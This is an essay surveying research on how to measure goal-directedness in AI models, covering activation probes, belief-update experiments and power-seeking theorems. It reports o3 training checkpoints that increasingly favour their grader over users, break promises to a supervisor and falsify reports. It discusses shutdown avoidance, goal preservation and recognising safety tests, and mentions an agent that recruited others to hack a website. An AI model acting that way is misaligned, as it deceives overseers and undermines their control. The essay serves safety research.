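Arghal and colleagues compared a model's behaviour with what it seemed to believe. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

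Objects that only looked like goals did affect the model. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because that is what they usually mean in games.

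The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict the contents of each grid square from the model's activations. It classified around 70% of squares correctly and did best on 11 × 11 grids, at 76%. A linear probe classified only 39% correctly on grids of that size. The decoded maps were blurry, but they usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

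Researchers can use the decoded map to check whether a bad move would have been sensible if that map were correct. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures may come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

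The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive at best. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, which explained them better than the decoded map did. Because the model has only four moves to choose from, a map that puts the goal slightly out of place would also match some of its mistakes by chance. The researchers edited the activations to move the goal or the model's position, but this changed the model's choices only when they edited all layers at once, and only at certain tokens. They describe these experiments as preliminary and leave the causal link open. The model therefore contains the information in the decoded map but may not use it to choose its moves.

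### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change a model's belief and observe which way its behaviour shifts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used such a test to study whether models seek high scores from their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs during training. A model that seeks high scores and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave alike unless they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

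Models can recognise such a conflict as a test if it is stated in the prompt, so the researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that described a world in which the belief was true. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behave, so that the models couldn't simply imitate behaviour they had read about.

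The method compares two copies of the same model. One copy reads that the grader prefers coding style f and that another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually express both rates as log-odds, so the measure still works when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

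They needed the opposing authority because an earlier version with only one authority had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy.

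They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the models sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little.

In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

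| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise close to 87% of the time, as one would expect if it already assumed the grader cared about finishing the task. The gap also widened on a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

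This experiment comes close to what Kenton and colleagues require, since it changes what the model believes an action will lead to and checks whether the policy adapts. It also specifies the goal more precisely than a general goal-directedness score would. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and they tested mainly coding tasks. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect another goal, as a schemer in Carlsmith's sense would.

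### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a formal model chosen by the researcher fits a system.

The main argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or relief from hunger. Each description fits the same behaviour, and one can always add another detail. The experiment with the enlarged goal area shows that this is a practical problem, because MEG gave a higher score to a description narrower than the reward used in training.

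MacDermott and colleagues also describe cases in which the measure seems to break down. In one, both directions lead the mouse into a black hole, so moving at random reaches it as well as any other behaviour would. MEG gives 0 here, as it does for anything the mouse can't influence. This seems reasonable if 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, which is how they interpret low scores, but a score of 0 doesn't prove that the goal is absent.

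Adding a second mouse creates a more serious problem. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the causal model contains a loop, and the calculations quickly become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. AI agents that work with people and other agents face this mutual dependence most of the time.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from the weights which task each had learned. The probe did no better than chance, though they acknowledge that its limitations could explain this. The experiment also compared weights across separate networks, so it provides little evidence about reading a goal from the activations of a single model, as Arghal and colleagues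 tried to do.

One reply is that the measurement is relative but not arbitrary. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but everyone who measures it in the same frame gets the same answer. Likewise, once researchers have fixed the variables and the class of utility functions, anyone who calculates the mouse's MEG gets 0.19. Orseau and colleagues built this relativity into their definition. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where they fit.

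Another reply is that a safety argument only needs to distinguish between descriptions of a goal that predict different behaviour in the conditions that matter, not to find the one true description. For example, describing o3's goal as approval from its grader or as approval from its developers predicted the same behaviour while the two agreed, but a test in which they disagreed could show which description was better. This works only for alternatives that somebody has thought to test. Two descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every test so far may still predict different behaviour later, as "go right" and "seek the coin" did for the game-playing agent.

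Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe systems in realistic simulations with many agents, without first attributing goals to them. That would avoid some disputes about definitions, but predicting behavior in conditions that weren't simulated would still require some account of which observations carry over to them.

### Heuristics and goals again

The inference from "it runs on heuristics" to "it has no goals" fails if goal-directedness is defined by MEG. The mouse with the fixed rule runs on two heuristics, going left if the cheese is on the left and right if it is on the right. It still has the highest possible MEG, because the measure depends only on behaviour.

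Adding heuristics to a system can raise the Bayesian odds that it is an agent. With two rules, the mouse has a 77% probability of being an agent after ten trials. With a hundred rules that all lead towards the cheese, the odds are about 10^28 to 1, because a single goal explains what would otherwise be a hundred coincidences. If the rules led in unrelated directions, the odds would favour a device. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

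The inference is strongest under Kenton and colleagues' definition. Under that definition, a fixed set of rules that would stay the same whatever its consequences is not an agent by itself, however well it performs. But a heuristic can respond to information about consequences. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. If heuristics produced that behaviour, some of them respond to what the model believes its grader will reward.

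If having a goal means containing a separate representation of the desired outcome, some networks may have goals and others may not. Arghal and colleagues could roughly decode the position of the goal square, but couldn't show that this representation guided the model's moves.

A developer worried that a system has a harmful goal should therefore find out how it responds when its usual route to the harmful outcome is blocked. A system that follows fixed rules can still do harm in familiar conditions, but blocking the route may be enough to stop it. A system that adapts may find another route, even if its parts are all heuristics.

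## What theorems about goal-directed agents prove

A system that finds another route when its usual one is blocked presumably knows something about what its actions do. Researchers have developed this idea into theorems showing that an agent with wide enough abilities must have learned a model of its world. The system may also have a reason to keep several routes open, whatever its goal. A second group of theorems shows that the best plan for most goals keeps options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

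### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The good regulator theorem, from 1970, shows under strong assumptions that a good controller follows a deterministic rule. That rule counts as the controller's model of the system, even if it takes the same action in every state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this result is much weaker than the claim people sometimes cite it to prove, that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it.

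Their own definition of a world model is stricter. It requires an estimate, with limited error, of every transition probability, which is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include video generators and learned simulators.

The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal and then choose actions. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of success on every goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The world must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities must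 not change over time. Anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate each transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When the mouse on the icy floor steps right from the middle, it lands on the right-hand square with probability 0.75. Suppose we don't know that probability, but can give the mouse goals and watch its first move.

We ask the agent to step right from the middle ten times, returning to the middle after each attempt. Before these attempts, it uses its first move to bet on how many times it will land on the right-hand square. It moves left to bet on at most k times, or right to bet on more than k, and it succeeds if the bet is correct. We then repeat the task with different values of k.

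| k | Chance of at most k landings | Chance of more than k landings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 78% | right |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | right |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | left |
| 9 | 94% | 6% | left |

An optimal mouse changes its bet at k = 8, so we estimate the probability as 8/10. The goal has a depth of 21 because the bet takes one step and each of the ten attempts takes two. At that depth, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.14, and the actual error is 0.05. A mouse with a failure rate of 0.2 might switch at k = 7 instead, because a 47% chance is more than four-fifths of a 53% chance.

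Longer goals require more accurate knowledge. With 1,000 attempts, the largest possible error is 0.014 for an optimal mouse and only 0.043 for one that succeeds a tenth as often as it could. But the bound is weak for rare events. If a step leads to an accident one time in a thousand, the bound at a depth of 21 allows an error of about 0.01, which is ten times the true probability. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense without having learned how likely rare accidents are.

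The theorem does not apply to agents with only short-term goals. If the mouse has to reach the right-hand square in one move, it should step right whether that works 51% or 99% of the time, so its choice shows which action is better but not by how much. Richens and colleagues prove that such choices put no limits on any transition probability. The same choices would be optimal in a world where every action had the same effect, and in that world the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

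### What the recovery leaves open

A model can be recoverable from an agent's policy without being represented and used inside the agent. A giant table listing the best move for every goal and history would pass the test, though it does no planning and has no separate part that stores the probabilities. Levine (2026) says in *Math for AI safety* that a closely related theorem implies nothing about how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. Richens and colleagues likewise say they haven't shown that agents use the model to plan. The reverse can also happen. The taxi model contained a good street map but broke down under detours.

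*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully see the state of the world, which makes the gap plainer. Suppose all three squares look the same to the mouse. It can still do as well as possible on the ten-attempt goal by placing the right bet and then wandering at random, since it will eventually make ten attempts. It never knows where it is or whether it has succeeded, and all it has to know about this world is which bet is more likely to win.

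Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. It also fails if the goals are about what the agent observes instead of the true state, because an agent to which everything looks the same could then be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. For agents that act at random, the failure rate has to be below one-half, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first move gets at least half of the best possible success rate, yet nothing can be learned from its choices.

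The procedure also assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goal it was given. If a mouse deliberately placed the worse bet, we would estimate the wrong probability. Levine notes that if we know neither what an agent wants nor what it believes, we can't determine both from its behaviour alone. A mouse that runs left may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the right. So the method is least reliable for a model suspected of hiding its abilities or aims.

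### Agents that adapt to a changed world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), an earlier paper by Richens and Tom Everitt, considers agents that keep the same goal while the world changes. It proves that an agent that performs nearly as well as possible under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

Levine explains the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients who have a certain gene and 20% of the rest, while treatment B cures 60% of everyone. If researchers set the share of patients with the gene to α, treatment A cures 0.2 + 0.7α of all patients. An optimal agent switches from B to A when this reaches 0.6, at an α of about 0.57. The switching point gives one equation relating the cure rates. Repeating this with other interventions gives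 more equations, until they determine the causal model of everything that affects the agent's score.

The theorem assumes that the agent learns which intervention has been made and that the researchers know how the agent is scored. It also covers only decisions that don't change the other variables the score depends on, which excludes long chains of consequences.

Adapting to changes in the world takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose two gauges on a machine always move together, either because the first drives the second or because the second drives the first. The transition probabilities can be the same in both cases, so an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is true. But if someone jams the first gauge, the second stops only if the first drives it, so the agent needs to know which drives which. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can be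 competent at new tasks without knowing the causal relation between variables that change at the same time, but needs that knowledge to be competent in altered environments.

### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

The first theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to a certain depth, but its proof uses only a small set of bets. A real network might do very well on some of those bets and fail completely on others, and the theorem would then not apply to it.

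Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and all of them failed completely at some goals. The recovery procedure still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 100, its average error was 0.156 for the agents with the least experience and 0.032 for those with the most. But the researchers had built these agents to learn a transition model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model known to be there, but not that a network built without one would acquire one.

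*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good average performance on a stated distribution of tasks instead of competence at every goal, and it also covers agents that can't see the whole state. One result concerns memory. Suppose a door looks the same after two different histories, but opens 75% of the time after one and 25% of the time after the other. An agent that remembers both histories identically can win only half its bets on the door, averaged over the two histories, which is a third less than the achievable 75%. An agent that does better must remember something that distinguishes the histories.

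The weaker condition gives a weaker conclusion, because an agent must make only the distinctions that its tasks require. This affects whether a model must learn to recognise safety tests. If telling a test from real use would improve its training score, the model is under pressure to remember the difference. If its score never depends on the difference, the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to track it, though the model may learn to anyway.

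Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) also prove a limited result in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An agent that can carry out a set of instructions across many tasks must have a partial world model, which covers the situations where those actions work. A robot that can reliably pick up any uncovered block must be able to predict what happens when it tries, but it needn't be able to predict what happens when it grasps at empty air. In simulated tabletop tasks, they used language models to propose workable actions and predict the results. Search with these partial models earned higher rewards than search with full ones. This is evidence that partial models are useful, but the experiment didn't test whether the language models had to learn them to become competent.

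Competence at a single goal reveals very little about an agent's environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who starts with no knowledge of a world's transition probabilities and then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. With n states and m actions, the policy provides n × log₂ m bits of information about the world. For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, but a full description needs 1,900 separate probabilities. The world-model theorems therefore get much of their strength from assuming that the agent is competent at many different goals.

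The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is also poorly suited to safety arguments, because it excludes worlds with irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. These are often the actions whose consequences we most want an agent to understand.

### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

Many people expect advanced agents to seek resources and avoid shutdown because doing so helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, make this idea precise by counting reward functions, which assign a number to each state of the world.

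Suppose an agent must first choose between switching off, which leaves it in the state Off forever, and carrying on to a junction, from which it can go to state A or state B and stay there. It maximizes its long-run average reward. Take any three different rewards, such as 3, 2 and 1, and assign them to the three final states in every possible order.

| Reward for Off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best plan |
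|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | carry on to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | carry on to B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | carry on to A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | carry on to B |

Carrying on is best for four of the six orderings. If there were 99 final states beyond the junction, it would be best for 99% of the orderings.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an ordering makes switching off best, exchanging the rewards of Off and A makes carrying on best. Different orderings stay different after the exchange, so the orderings that favour switching off can't outnumber those that favour carrying on. The same argument works whenever the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, once we relabel the states. The proof doesn't depend on a particular set of rewards or on any assumption about the agent's internals.

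Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it, excluding the state's own reward and rescaling for how heavily the agent discounts the future. In the example, the junction has a power of 2.67, the average of the larger of the two rewards for A and B. Off has a power of 2. Power here means the ability to get whatever one values and doesn't involve control over other people.

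The paper also includes a conjecture that optimal agents which care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. This conjecture is closer than the theorem to what people fear, but Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the paper gives little argument for it.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Trained networks are not optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents", then tries to extend the theory to learned policies.

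The extension, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, covers any decision procedure that depends on an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable if rearranging the parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger set. For example, suppose a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number redirects the choice from A to B, and five of the six settings lead to B. This procedure is retargetable even though it isn't intelligent and has no goal. In Pac-Man, staying alive leaves far more outcomes open than dying does, so a retargetable player stays alive for most settings of its parameter.

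A procedure that always chooses A, whatever the number, is not retargetable, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether a training process is retargetable therefore has to be tested by experiment. If an agent explores so little that it never discovers state B, raising the reward for B won't change what it learns. Developers might also train a model to accept shutdown whatever task it has. If that training worked, changing the task would not change whether the model accepts shutdown, and the theorem would give no reason to expect it to resist.

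Even for a retargetable process, a result that holds for most settings may not hold for most systems, because developers don't choose the rewards, data and instructions they train with at random. In the example with six numbers, someone who always chose 1 would always get A.

Levine cites a later essay by Turner, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), as a reason not to assume that an agent trained on a reward will seek that reward once in use. The game-playing agent, for example, learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. If a trained agent often pursues something other than its reward, the optimal policy for that reward is a poor guide to its behaviour. The theorem would then have to be about the goals that training produces, but it does not model how training produces them.

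### From most goals to the ones agents learn

Critics most directly challenge the inference from what is true of most reward functions to what is true of the ones agents learn. This inference, like the counting argument for scheming, needs a premise about how much weight training gives to each possibility.

Thorstad gives the example of a person who can either help an old woman across the street or rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most ways of assigning the person's values to those options favour a crime. The person is still no more likely to commit one, because upbringing and moral learning do not select values by shuffling them.

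The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a group of connected states that the agent can never leave once it enters, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and only A and B lie beyond the junction, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland for ten of every twelve orderings, so most reward functions now favour going there.

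A defender of the theorem can reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so Dreamland should count as one outcome. Thorstad finds this plausible but points out that it gives up the original argument, which treated every rearrangement of the rewards alike. A defender could instead say that the real world offers an agent that keeps running far more outcomes that differ in important ways. That seems right to many people, but it is a claim about which differences agents care about, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

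Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the idea differently, by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were selected at random. Gallow finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping one's present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that this gives little reason to expect agents to disempower people. Removing humanity might close off options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with, and a bias towards keeping options open is not a drive to make them as secure as possible.

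The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. The post *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* reports on a paper its author wrote with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, which concludes that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent could let people change its goals without being irrational. It might still resist, for example because training had rewarded persistence.

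An agent also won't necessarily do everything that would help it. Money would help most people with most of their aims, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires agents that would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments show that agents would do this. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published an extension for trained agents in 2023, but Thorstad expects many of the same objections to apply to theorems built on Turner's model.

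Thorstad's positive case, that capable systems will probably learn better values, is less convincing. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence searching for a cure for cancer, refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the work. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with a task to finish. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they took it up. This shows that agents can pursue a harmful goal that no human gave them, though it doesn't show that they wanted power.

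Levine says that a theory that could predict, from a system's training, what the system will in effect try to achieve would be an important advance in AI safety. Such a theory would show how much weight to give each reward function, which counting them does not. Until one exists, measuring what a particular model pursues gives better evidence of whether it will seek power than calculating the share of possible goals that would favour doing so. The experiments that changed a model's beliefs about its grader are an example of such measurement.
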